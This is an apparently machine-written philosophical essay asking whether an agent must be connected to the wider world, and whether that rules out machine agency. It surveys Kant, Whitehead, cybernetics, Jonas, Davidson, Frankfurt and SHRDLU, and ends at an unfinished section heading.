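# Does an agent have to be connected to the wider world? The question and its application to machines

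## The claim and what "connected" can mean

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. The concept distinguishes systems that do things, like a person opening a window, from systems in which things merely happen, like the window swinging. Philosophers have mainly applied this distinction to intentional human action, but some theorists now extend it to bacteria, and computer scientists speak of software agents. Many people resist calling software an agent. One reason they give is that a machine only runs through its steps and has no contact with the world beyond them, so it never really does anything.

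No single text states this thought as a general thesis about agency. It turns up in pieces, in writing on computation, biology, meaning and robots. One plain version comes from the writer and artist James Bridle, whom Vaughan-Lee interviewed in *An Ecological Technology*. Bridle was discussing the "automatic machine" that the mathematician Alan Turing described in the 1930s, the theoretical model for almost every computer now in use. It takes a set of instructions and steps through them, which in Bridle's view makes it a kind of closed system, with very little awareness of anything outside its own programming. Bridle's subject was computation and intelligence, so a conclusion about agency takes a further step. Written out, the argument is short:

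1. An agent must be connected to the wider world.
2. A machine is not connected to the wider world.
3. So a machine is not an agent.

Here, "the wider world" means the physical universe outside the system and outside any simulation it runs in. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who accepts the two premises has to accept the conclusion. The remaining question is whether the premises are true.

Premise 1 makes connection a necessary condition of agency, which means that nothing can be an agent without it. In many countries, being at least eighteen is a necessary condition of voting, but meeting it is not enough, since many people over eighteen may not vote either. Because Premise 1 covers every agent, a single agent without the connection would refute it. If the premise is about what agency is, and not just about the agents that happen to exist, a merely possible agent would be enough, which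 is why philosophers use imaginary cases. Similarly, one connected machine would refute Premise 2 as a claim about all machines. But refuting a premise only leaves the conclusion unproved and does not show that it is false, because a machine might be connected and still fail to be an agent for some other reason.

Two such reasons often accompany the claim about isolation. One is that a computer is a mechanism, meaning that the organised causal working of its parts fully explains its behaviour. In *Machines and Beings*, Wyard defines machines as systems whose causes we can trace to programmers or operators outside them, and looks for agency where causal chains disappear, for all practical purposes, inside a complex object. Wyard's *Digital Computers will Always be Machines* applies this to computers, arguing that everything they do goes back to a programmer, a stimulus from the environment,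 or both. This is nearly the reverse of Bridle's complaint that computers have too little of the outside in them. Someone could hold both views, but only by using "connected" in two senses.

The other reason is that a machine's goals come from somebody else. At a symposium in May 2026, which Facal (2026) reported in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre granted that AI systems interact with their surroundings and adapt to them, but objected that people assign their goals. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, likewise rest much of their case against current AI on its pre-programmed objectives. Jeff Sebo, another speaker at the symposium, warned against applying a stricter standard to AI than to humans, whom biology and upbringing also shape. This dispute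 is about where goals come from, so a machine could be connected to the world in every way and still be denied agency because people assigned its goals.

### Six readings of "connected"

In its weakest sense, "connected" means causally linked, so that some physical influence passes between the system and what lies outside it. Every running computer has such a link, even without a network connection, because it draws power and gives off heat. A stone warmed by the sun has one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* mentions a very broad sense in which things act on one another whenever they enter into causal relationships, and agency in that sense is virtually everywhere. This reading is trivial because it makes premise 1 true of anything physical and premise 2 plainly false. Such a link also does little to make something an agent. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and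 Rohde, 2009) accepts that any individual system inevitably exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, but denies that this kind of exchange amounts to action.

A stricter reading requires a sensorimotor loop, in which the system's actions change its environment and so change what it senses next. A rain gauge registers the weather without altering it, and a lighthouse sends out light without registering anything, so neither has such a loop. Some computers have one and others don't, depending on what their builders have attached to them, so this reading requires checking premise 2 machine by machine.

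The missing connection could instead be reference, the relation by which a word or an internal state is about a particular thing. Suppose a computer's memory holds the number 17. It may stand for a temperature in Oslo or the price of a shirt, and on one familiar view only the people who use the machine make it stand for either. Physical influence doesn't obviously help, since heat from the room reaches the memory chip without making the number about the room. Kiverstein et al. (2022), in *The FEP and Artificial Agency*, call this family of difficulties the problem of meaning, whose other names include the symbol grounding problem and the frame problem. They see the task as building agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals, which has more to do with the origin of goals than with reference. Reference is a demanding condition, and it is hard to apply because philosophers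 disagree about what it takes to satisfy it.

Connection can also mean material exchange, the intake and output of matter and energy by which a living thing keeps itself in existence. A computer doesn't depend on its power supply in this way, since it can sit unplugged on a shelf for years and stay intact. A cell that can no longer feed itself eventually falls apart, because it has to make and repair its own parts out of what it takes in. According to *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), a cell must constantly do physical work to maintain the constraints that keep it far from equilibrium, the inert state into which it would otherwise run down. Present-day computers do nothing of the kind, so premise 2 seems safe on this meaning of "connected". Premise 1 still needs a reason why a thing would have to rebuild itself in order to act.

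The same paper also offers the reading closest to the everyday picture of a sealed-off machine. It borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between a small world, whose possible states and problems are all specified beforehand, and a large world, where they are not. Chess is a small world, while running a restaurant kitchen is a large one because problems can arise that nobody had thought of. The paper argues that an algorithm's world remains a small world however much it grows, and is "maximally isolated" from the ambiguity of physical reality. Connection on this view means exposure to a large world. Narrow training can leave a program helpless outside the conditions it has met. Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, cites a program that had learned the Atari game Breakout but struggled once the paddle sat higher on the screen, a change to which human players adapted quickly.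 But one program's failure doesn't establish the paper's claim about all algorithms, which needs a separate argument.

On the broadest, metaphysical reading, to be an agent is to stand in some relation to the universe as a whole. The theorist Karen Barad holds a view close to this. As Striano explains in *Can Artificial Agents Act?*, Barad treats agency as something that happens within a web of material relations, whereas the usual view treats it as something an individual possesses. Striano accepts part of Barad's view but objects to the rest because one part of a system can plainly drive another, as an assembly line sets the pace of its workers. Striano concludes that AI systems are agents. The two-premise argument faces a simpler difficulty on this reading. If everything stands in this relation to the universe, so does a laptop, and the reading is as trivial as the causal one.

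Bridle's interview shows how easily these senses of "connected" can be confused. Bridle contrasts the closed automatic machine with what Turing called an oracle machine, and gives as an example the British lottery computers that took their random numbers from neon tubes. Passing cosmic particles disturb the current in the gas, so Bridle says the tube "is connected to the universe". (Turing's oracle was a mathematical device that answers questions no step-by-step procedure can settle; the cosmic interpretation is Bridle's.) The tube adds a causal link that the computer can read. It does not create a feedback loop, because the numbers drawn have no effect on the gas, and it gives the machine nothing to refer to. Bridle also insists that all computers are bound to the earth by the minerals in them and the pollution from the data centres that house them, so even the "closed" machine is causally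 connected to the world. The argument therefore has to use "connected" in the same sense in both premises.

### When, and to what

On each reading, Premise 1 might require that an agent be connected now, or only that it have been connected at some time. A woman asleep in a dark, silent room has very little exchange with the world outside, but she has had a lifetime of it already. The version about the past is much harder to refute, since a counterexample would have to be an agent with no history of contact at all. It is also much harder to use against machines, because people designed every one of them and many have learned from records of the world that people made. A defender who relies on past connection must therefore explain what kind of history counts, and why a childhood or an evolutionary lineage qualifies when a training run does not. Participants at the 2026 symposium raised the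 similar question of whether agency depends on development, evolution or the experience of being mortal, and Facal records no agreement on it.

"Connected" also leaves open what the agent is connected to. Definitions of agency nearly always mention an environment, meaning whatever the system senses and acts on. Barandiaran and colleagues start from a description they hope nobody will dispute, in which an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, within a specific environment. That environment could be a pond or a world simulated by a computer program. The argument requires that every agent needs the wider world, which is a much stronger claim than that every agent needs some environment. Miller argues that agents must be able to sense and manipulate the external world they inhabit, yet she allows that something could be an agent over a limited world, such as that of a simple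 game, with agency limited to match. If so, contact with the wider world seems necessary for having a great deal of agency, but not for having any.

### Which kind of agency

It also matters how much agency the claim is about. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, an agent acts when its desires, beliefs and intentions cause its movements in the right way. For Harry Frankfurt, a person must also be able to want to have, or to be rid of, the desires that move them. Moral agency requires still more, since a moral agent can deserve blame. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts with a purpose, but nobody holds it guilty of theft. The least demanding kind is minimal agency, which is goal-directed action without reflection or responsibility. Some theorists attribute it to bacteria or simple animals.

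The two-premise argument is strongest if it holds for minimal agency. If the simplest kind of action needs a connection to the wider world, then presumably every richer kind built on it does too. Showing that moral responsibility requires a life among other people would not show that the simplest kind of action needs such a connection. This reasoning assumes that the richer kinds include the simpler, as they do in Sebo's scheme of minimal, intentional and rational agency. Not every theory fits this ordering. Barandiaran and colleagues make metabolic self-maintenance part of minimal agency, which excludes present machines from even the simplest kind. Daniel Dennett's approach, on which a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well, might count the same machines as agents of a richer kind.

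Consciousness, meaning having experiences, is another separate matter. Formosa and colleagues hold that a bacterium swimming towards nutrients behaves purposefully without being conscious, and they allow that future machines could have basic agency without consciousness. Others hold that moral agency, at least, requires consciousness. Either way, an argument that machines lack experiences would need different premises from these.

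Some philosophers treat agency as one basis for moral status, which a being has if it matters for its own sake. Showing that no machine can be an agent would therefore remove one reason for extending moral concern to machines. Sebo ties moral status more closely to intentional and rational agency than to minimal agency, so showing that a machine is a minimal agent would not by itself establish that we owe it anything.

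### Six test cases

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in short straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a new direction. It compares the current concentration of a nutrient with that of a few seconds ago and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so on average it drifts towards food. It eats the food it finds and uses it to rebuild itself and divide.

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools. At a set temperature, the strip closes a circuit and turns on the heating. As the room warms, the strip straightens and opens the circuit again. This is the textbook example of feedback. A person chose the set temperature, and the thermostat would work the same way in an empty house.

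In the Breakout example, the player slides a paddle sideways to bounce a ball at targets. One computer runs both the game and the program that plays it. The program receives the state of the screen and picks a movement, and the game returns a new state, whether or not anyone is watching. The computer is a sealed system, meaning that no data pass in or out during the run, although electricity still goes in and heat comes out.

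In the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, a living human brain floats in a tank of nutrients, and a computer feeds its nerves the signals that a body would have sent. When the brain sends the command to raise an arm, the computer adjusts the signals so that an arm seems to rise. The thought experiment has two versions, which differ in the brain's history. In one, a surgeon removed the brain from an adult last night. In the other, the brain grew in the tank and never had a body.

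A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next piece of text. In its simplest form, it receives a passage, returns a continuation and stops. It has no camera and cannot operate anything, and its words affect the world only through people who read them. Nearly all the text it learned from, however, was written by people who interacted with the world.

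The last case is the same model with tools. Other software treats some of the model's output as commands to search the web, run a program, send a message or move a robot's arm, and feeds the results back to the model as new text. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) describes a working example, GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that monitors an engineer's files, tracks the changes and writes or alters code in response. The trained network can be identical with or without the tools.

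## Organisms, mechanisms and purpose, 1790 to 1978

### The watch and the tree

The best-known contrast between living things and machines comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). In a watch, each part is there for the sake of the others, and one wheel moves the next. But no wheel makes another wheel, and no watch makes other watches. A watch doesn't replace a missing part or repair itself. Its parts and their shape come from outside it, from a watchmaker who had an idea of the whole. In an organised being, Kant's term for a living thing, the parts produce one another, so it has "formative power" in addition to the "moving power" that is all a machine has.

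Kant provisionally defined a natural purpose as a thing that is "both cause and effect of itself". His example is a tree. It produces other trees of its kind, and it produces itself as it grows, by taking in raw matter and turning it into material that nothing outside the tree could have supplied. Its parts also keep one another alive. The tree produces its leaves, and it dies if they are repeatedly stripped off.

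None of this depends on how much contact a thing has with the world. Kant distinguished inner purposiveness from usefulness to something else. Sandy soil suits pine trees, but that gives nobody a reason to think the sea left the sand there for the pines. An organised being, by contrast, is something people have to think of as a purpose even when they consider it by itself. The tree needs soil and water, so it has what the previous section called material exchange, but it differs from the watch in what it does with the material. The watch falls short because its form came entirely from somebody else, which is close to the opposite of being isolated.

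Kant thought no human being could hope to understand how mechanical causes alone produce even a blade of grass. But he attributed this to the human mind, which has to work from the parts of a thing to the whole, and he allowed that a different kind of mind might find the mechanical explanation. For him the idea of a natural purpose is "regulative", meaning that it guides the study of organisms without establishing what ultimately produces them. He didn't claim to have shown that organisms are not mechanisms, so anyone who cites him as proof that living things escape mechanical explanation overstates his position. Most people also wouldn't say that a tree acts, though it makes itself, so making oneself may not be enough for agency.

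Comparisons between bodies and machines were already old by 1790. In *Homo ex Machina*, Esposito (2025) identifies two conceptions of a machine underlying them. In the ancient conception, a machine is a device that assists or replaces human labour, so its definition refers to human needs. In the other, which René Descartes made influential in the seventeenth century, a machine is an arrangement of bodies that move in determinate ways, and it can serve as a model for anything in nature, including the human body. People who call a computer "just a machine" may mean a tool, which implies a user whose purposes it serves, or an arrangement of parts that produces regular motion, in which case an animal may be a machine too.

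### Connected to everything

Kant looked for the difference inside the organism, but in the system of the British mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1861–1947), nothing has an inside that is independent of everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred North Whitehead* gives his main doctrine as the view that the world consists of deeply interdependent processes and events, where most people see largely independent objects. In *Process and Reality* (1929) he called the basic events "actual entities". Lowe (1951), in *Whitehead's Metaphysical System*, describes them as pulses of experience, mostly unconscious. Each pulse takes in the events that came before it, combines them into something new, and then becomes part of the past that later events have to take in. No two start from exactly the same past, because each has its own position in the universe.

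On Whitehead's view, everything in a computer is connected to the universe about as fully as anything could be, and so is everything in a stone. Lowe explains that Whitehead put God and "the most trivial puff of existence" on the same level as far as the basic principles go. Cobb adds in *Why I Am Not A Whiteheadian* that Whitehead credited each subatomic particle with some agency in its own becoming. If connection to the universe made something an agent, a stone would qualify as easily as a person, and the concept of an agent could no longer separate things that act from things that don't.

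Whitehead's followers do distinguish people from stones, but by a different feature. Everyday things such as frogs and mountains are what Whitehead called "societies", groups of events that pass a common character from one to the next. In 1936 the American philosopher Charles Hartshorne, who developed many of Whitehead's ideas, introduced the concept of a compound individual, which he and later process thinkers contrasted with an aggregate. In a compound individual, such as an animal with a mind, the many events in the body feed into one dominant series of experiences, which in turn influences the body. An aggregate, such as a stone, has no dominant series. Each particle in the stone responds to its surroundings, but the stone as a whole does not, and its movement is only the sum of its particles' movements.

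Process thinkers such as David Ray Griffin put computers in the same class as stones. Engineers make a computer by arranging parts so that each responds to its neighbours in a fixed way. On this view, however intricate the arrangement, no single experience takes in what happens across all the chips and acts on it as one. The computer could contain countless tiny agents and still not be an agent itself. Because this argument is about unity, adding sensors or a faster network connection would not answer it.

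This view's weakness is that nobody knows how to check from outside whether something has a dominant experience. A brain also consists of cells that respond to their neighbours. People know from their own case that unified experience accompanies the brain's activity, and they infer the same of animals because animals behave in a unified way, but a machine might also behave that way. It is also odd that the view would exclude plants, Kant's model of an organised being. Whitehead compared a plant to a democracy, with no part in charge, so it would lack the unity that the view requires of an agent.

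The Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Computer Science* gives another argument against conscious computers. One common kind of computer memory stores each 1 as an electric charge. The charge leaks away and the circuits have to refresh it, but they read any sufficient charge as a 1. The device is therefore a computer because its measured states exactly match a mathematical system. The article infers that a computer as such is only a set of measurements, and so is neither creative nor conscious. This seems to confuse the device with a description of it, since the physical device has all the properties that the description leaves out. Similarly, a record of only whether each nerve cell was firing would leave out most of what is in a brain, but it would not follow that the brain lacked those things.

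### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a test for purpose that made no mention of inner experience. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between how things are and a goal. The resulting paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

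Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, considered only what passes between an object and its surroundings, and deliberately left out the object's internal organisation, which Kant had thought decisive. They defined behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object itself is the source of the energy it puts out, and purposeful if one may interpret it as directed towards a goal. A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

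Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock is useful to people, but its motion isn't directed at any final condition. By contrast, the group called machines such as a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful". The torpedo steers by negative feedback, which means that the difference between its present state and the goal controls what it does next, so as to reduce that difference.

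A thermostat, which the 1943 paper doesn't mention, works on the same principle. Suppose someone sets it to 20 degrees, its switch closes at 19 and opens at 21, and it is 5 degrees outside. The room starts at 21 with the heating off and loses about one and a half degrees an hour through the walls. After about eighty minutes it has cooled to 19, and a metal strip in the thermostat has bent far enough to close the circuit and start the boiler. The room then gains about three degrees an hour, even with the heat loss. After another forty minutes it is back at 21, the strip opens the circuit, and the cycle begins again. If someone opens a window, the room cools faster, so the boiler comes on sooner and runs for longer without anyone touching the controls.

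The feedback is negative because cold leads to heating, which removes the cold. If the switch worked backwards, so that warmth turned the boiler on, the feedback would be positive and a warm room would keep getting hotter. The thermostat satisfies the 1943 definition of active behaviour only together with the boiler, since the strip supplies none of the heat.

Rosenblueth and colleagues supported their comparison of machines with organisms by describing a way both can fail. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, then overcorrect in the other direction, until it misses the light altogether. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, have a similar difficulty. When they lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main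 function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The resemblance is good evidence that bodies use feedback, but it doesn't show that having a purpose involves nothing more than feedback.

On this account, part of having a purpose is being connected to something outside the system. According to the paper, a system needs signals from its goal at some time in order to reach it, but not throughout. A frog's strike at a fly is too fast for the frog to correct on the way, so any guidance has to come beforehand. The definition requires surroundings and a goal within them, but not contact with the wider world, and nothing in it obviously rules out surroundings that a computer program produces. It also allows for deterministic systems, since a machine can correct its errors even if earlier events fixed every correction.

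The American philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) noted that even a static object would count as behaving if other things moved around it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without quietly relying on human purposes. The heating system keeps the room near 20 degrees, but it also uses up gas and wears out the boiler, so why is only the first of these its goal? A reasonable answer, on the feedback account, is that the system acts to restore the temperature if someone opens a window but does nothing to compensate for a rise in the price of gas. This test identifies what the system regulates without relying on what its owner wants. Taylor could still say that regulating something is less than having it as a purpose.

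His other main objection, that people often pursue things that don't exist, is harder to answer. Someone who searches the kitchen for matches, not knowing that a flatmate threw them away, is acting with a purpose, but no signal can come from matches that aren't there. Taylor himself thought that purposeful behaviour comes from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. The example is also a problem for any theory on which an agent needs a causal link to the thing it is after. It doesn't show that an agent can do without an environment, since the searcher still sees the drawers and feels inside them.

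Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to nearly everything in the original paper. They described a car chasing a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if automatic sensors and controls were steering it instead of a driver. It may make no difference to predicting where the car will go next. But on Taylor's view, only a driver would have a purpose of their own, because a driver wants to hit the man and the controls don't want anything.

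### Feedback without need

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas tried to explain what the controls lack. He published a critique of cybernetics in 1953 and included a version of it in his book *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Jonas distinguished having a purpose from carrying one out. A torpedo has something like senses and muscles, linked by feedback, but reaching the ship makes no difference to the torpedo. In an animal, appetite or fear comes between sensing and moving. The animal chases its prey because it is hungry, and it is hungry because it has to keep taking in matter to survive. An organism has something to lose because it exists only as long as it remains active, unlike a machine, which survives being switched off.

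Jonas's argument gives the material-exchange reading of Premise 1 the reason it needed. He holds that a thing must maintain itself in order to act because otherwise no outcome could be good or bad for it, and its apparent goal would really be someone else's. Connecting a thermostat to more sensors would not help. Building a robot that looks for a socket when its battery runs low would not seem to help either, because a robot that fails to find one merely stops, and anyone can restart it later.

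Not everything organisms do fits this picture. A worker honeybee usually dies from stinging a mammal, and people go on hunger strike. Jonas's defenders can say that need makes purposes possible, and that an organism may then acquire purposes that work against its own survival. That is plausible, but it weakens the link between need and any particular action. It also raises the question of whether something could have purposes that did not arise from need.

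According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas held that cybernetics had failed as a scientific theory of purpose, and that the reality of purpose rests on phenomenology, the study of experience as one lives through it. In his view, people know what striving is because they are living bodies that strive, and they recognise it in other living things. Later biologists tried to give the idea of a self-producing system a scientific basis. But Rosenblueth and colleagues could accept everything Jonas said about metabolism and still call the torpedo purposeful, because by "purpose" they meant a pattern of correction, while Jonas meant having a stake in the outcome.

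### Does a mechanical explanation leave room for action?

In his 1968 article *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, the American philosopher Norman Malcolm raised a problem that goes beyond machines. If a complete mechanical explanation of a thing's movements excludes action, it excludes action in people as well.

Malcolm's example is a man who climbs a ladder to get his hat from a roof. If scientists could explain his every movement by the firing of nerve cells and the contraction of muscles, without mentioning what he intended, then Malcolm concluded that the man would have climbed the ladder just the same without any intention of getting his hat. Malcolm didn't think that the explanation in terms of nerve cells could be a deeper version of the ordinary explanation in terms of intentions. He argued that the connection between wanting something and trying to get it is part of what "wanting"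 means, whereas scientists have to discover the laws of the nervous system, and those laws might have been different. He also saw a paradox in asserting that all human behaviour is mechanical, because asserting something is itself an intentional act.

The step about the hat is open to a simple reply. Suppose that the man's intention is, or consists in, a state of his brain. Then if he had lacked the intention, his brain would have been in a different state, and he might well have stayed on the ground. The scientists' explanation could therefore include the intention without using the word "intention".

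Donald Davidson had already argued, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), that reasons must be causes if they are to explain what people do. Suppose a woman at a party is tired and also dislikes one of the guests. Both are reasons to leave early, but she can still leave only because she is tired. Since both reasons justify leaving, something else must make one of them the reason she acted on. Davidson's answer was that she acted on the reason that caused her to leave. He later argued that every mental event is also a physical event, which would allow the same event to appear in explanations by reasons and by nerve cells.

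Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion by considering chess computers. An engineer can explain a computer's move by the electrical states of its circuits, while an opponent who knows nothing about circuits can predict the same move by assuming that the computer wants to save its queen and knows the rules. Even if the engineer's explanation is complete, the opponent's prediction is no less reliable. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is just being predictable in this way, and he later asked how much one would have to add to a thermostat before one could seriously say that it had beliefs. Critics find this view too generous, since assuming that a thing has beliefs may help to predict it even if it has none. But Davidson's argument doesn't depend on Dennett's view of belief, and if either of them is right, being a mechanism doesn't by itself prevent a thing from acting.

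Davidson recognised a difficulty in his own account. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement and would have justified it, yet he didn't let go on purpose. A movement is an action only if it comes from the agent's reasons in the right way, and philosophers have struggled to say what the right way is.

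In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters is whether the agent guides the movement while it takes place, not what happened before it. An agent can guide a movement without constantly intervening. A driver who is happy with his car's speed and direction may let it coast downhill without touching anything, and he is still in control because he is ready to brake or steer. The nervous climber has no such control over his hand.

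For Frankfurt, behaviour is purposive when a mechanism would correct it if something pushed it off course. This is close to the idea of 1943, but Frankfurt added that purposive behaviour is an action only if the agent guides it. A mechanism in the body regulates how far a person's pupils widen in the dark, but the person does not widen them. Frankfurt also compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy is moving by strings. The movements could look alike, but the spider guides them only in the first case. A spider presumably has no thoughts about its reasons, so this kind of action extends well beyond human beings.

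It is less clear whether Frankfurt's distinction applies to the thermostat. The thermostat and boiler compensate for an open window, as his definition of purposive behaviour requires. But in the pupil example there is a whole person who could have been guiding the movement and isn't, whereas a thermostat is little more than its regulating mechanism. One could say that the guidance is the thermostat's own, or that there is nothing for it to belong to. Frankfurt's examples of the spider and the pupils show that the distinction is real, but they don't give a rule for applying it to something so simple.

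Helen Steward argues that action is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she says that to act is to settle something, such as whether one's arm goes up now. If determinism is true, earlier events have already settled everything, so agents have nothing left to settle and there are no actions. She applies this to many animals as well as to people, so her argument isn't about reflection or moral responsibility. Her critics reply that an agent can still settle a matter, in the sense that the outcome depends on what the agent does. If a man climbs a ladder to fetch a hat, whether the hat comes down depends on his climbing, even if the state of the world a century ago made it certain that he would climb.

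On Steward's view, a fully deterministic computer is not an agent because its future is already fixed, whether or not it is connected to the world. Giving it cameras and arms would not change that, and a deterministic animal living in a forest would not be an agent either. Adding chance would not be enough. A roulette wheel whose result was undetermined would still settle nothing, because it would not control the result as an agent must.

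### Causes from outside

Wyard's argument that computers are only machines because their causes lie outside them looks similar to Steward's, but he applies it unevenly. He judges computers such as the chess machine Deep Blue by whether someone could trace the causes in principle, but judges people, whose brains are far more complex, by whether anyone can do so in practice. If determinism is true, every human action also has causes from before the person was born, so nobody is an agent by the first standard. The second would count a computer as an agent if it were too complicated for anyone to follow, and it could lose that status once engineers had better instruments for tracing its causes.

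Wyard sees part of this problem. He grants that people may find agency in the brain only because they don't yet know enough about how it works, and that with more knowledge human agency might turn out to be an illusion, but he doubts it. His doubt may be reasonable, but it gives no reason to treat people and computers differently.

*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on determinism. It argues that an agent must have original agency, and that no machine can have it because somebody designs and programs every machine. In its example, a paranoid survivalist named Ted rigs up a gun with strings and pulleys to fire at anyone who opens his door. If it kills the postman, the killing is Ted's doing. Ted then builds a wheeled robot that scans faces and shoots anyone who isn't in its database of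 friends, to which it adds people when it sees Ted talking to them normally. One day it shoots a substitute postman. The text argues that putting the robot in a secure psychiatric hospital would make no more sense than putting the strings there, and concludes that both have only agency derived from Ted. It adds that training a program by reward or by artificial evolution doesn't change this, because the program's agency then derives from whoever gives the rewards or directs the evolution.

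The hospital test is really about responsibility. If a man trains a dog to attack visitors, he is to blame when it bites somebody, but the dog still does the biting. Something similar might be true of the robot, so the example doesn't rule out minimal agency.

The label "derived" also covers cases that Frankfurt's account would separate. The same text discusses an android, borrowed from the philosopher Susan Wolf, whose programmer controls everything it thinks and does from moment to moment. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi reasonably compares this to a remotely operated vehicle, whose agency is the operator's. The android is in the same position as the spider on strings. Ted's robot is different because, although Ted decided what it would aim at, it finds and follows its targets without him guiding its movements.

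The 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues suggests a harder test with its remark that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether born or synthesised in a laboratory. Suppose chemists made a living cat identical to one that had been born, and both were stalking a bird. It would be strange to say that only one of them was doing anything. A defender of original agency could reply that the laboratory cat gets hungry, which makes its goals its own whoever designed it. But then the argument rests on need, as Jonas's does, and it doesn't matter whether the cat had a designer.

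The objection about outside causes is also in tension with the objection about isolation. If engineers gave the sealed computer that plays Breakout a camera and a robot arm, they would weaken the objection that it is not an agent because it has no contact with the wider world. They would also strengthen the objection that it is not an agent because everything it does comes from outside, since the light in the room would now help determine its behaviour. Disconnecting the camera would have the opposite effect. If both objections are about the amount of outside influence, nothing the engineers do will answer both.

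A person can consistently hold both objections by requiring an agent to get some things from outside and others from within. Kant's tree takes its matter from the soil and gives that matter its own form. Likewise, an agent might have to take in information or food from its surroundings, while its goals and the control of its movements come from its own organisation. This demand is coherent, and present machines may fail it. But connecting a machine to the world or disconnecting it cannot settle whether it meets the requirement about goals and control. The same test applies to a woman whose genes, upbringing and surroundings explain everything she does. If she passes because she guides her own movements and her goals have become her own, then having outside causes doesn't disqualify her, and it can't be what disqualifies a computer.

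## Toy worlds, symbols and brains in vats, 1970 to 1990

### The blocks world

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program whose surroundings, unlike those of the thermostat and the torpedo, existed only inside a computer. The program, SHRDLU, controlled a simulated robot arm above a simulated table with coloured blocks and pyramids on it. A person typed commands and questions in ordinary English, SHRDLU typed replies, and a screen showed the arm at work.

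A conversation in Sarah Lawrence College's *SHRDLU the Robot* opens with the command "Pick up a big red block", and SHRDLU answers "OK". The larger of the two red blocks on the table had a green cube on top. The arm could lift only a block with nothing on it, so the program first had to find a free space for the cube, which the command had not mentioned. According to Cardiff University's *Winograd's SHRDLU*, one part of the program held rules about how the blocks behave, another deduced facts from those rules, and a third drew the results on the display. SHRDLU could also explain its moves from its record of the steps. If a person kept asking why, it eventually answered that it had acted because the person asked it to.

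SHRDLU has a thin sensorimotor loop, since its moves change the arrangement of the blocks, and the arrangement affects its later moves. But it reads the blocks' positions from the computer's record instead of sensing them, and a block's position is nothing more than what that record says. The arm cannot drop a block or misjudge a distance, so the program never has to detect and correct a mistake. For Harry Frankfurt, an agent guides a movement by being ready to correct it, and SHRDLU has very little to correct. The program that plays Breakout has more to correct for, because the ball keeps moving whatever the player does.

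Many researchers hoped to duplicate human intelligence by building programs like this for larger and larger "micro-worlds", as their best-known critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, recalled in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998). He objected that a micro-world is not a small piece of the human world. A child who picks up a block knows that it is a toy, that it belongs to somebody, that it can be a present and that it hurts if someone throws it. Each of these facts depends on others about owning, giving and being hurt that are not specific to blocks. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, therefore denied that facts about blocks make up a world. They held that blocks belong to the world of children, which also includes purposes, skills and shared ways of doing things. Similarly, they held that the world of business is part of the human world because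 the people in it already know how to live in the rest. Joining a blocks program to a shop program would not supply that knowledge.

The philosopher John Haugeland remarked in 1985 that to dwell on SHRDLU's particular shortcomings is "to miss the fundamental limitation" (quoted in The Universe of Discourse's *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds*, 2026). He thought the limitation was the micro-world itself, because Winograd had removed from it everything that would call for real understanding.

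The objection held up well as a prediction about that research programme, since nobody reached general intelligence by joining hand-written micro-worlds together. But Dreyfus was asking what it takes to understand things as people do. Agency may require less, since a bacterium doesn't share in human practices either. His argument gives a good reason to deny that SHRDLU does what a child does with blocks, but it doesn't settle whether SHRDLU acts at all within its small domain.

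### The room and the robot

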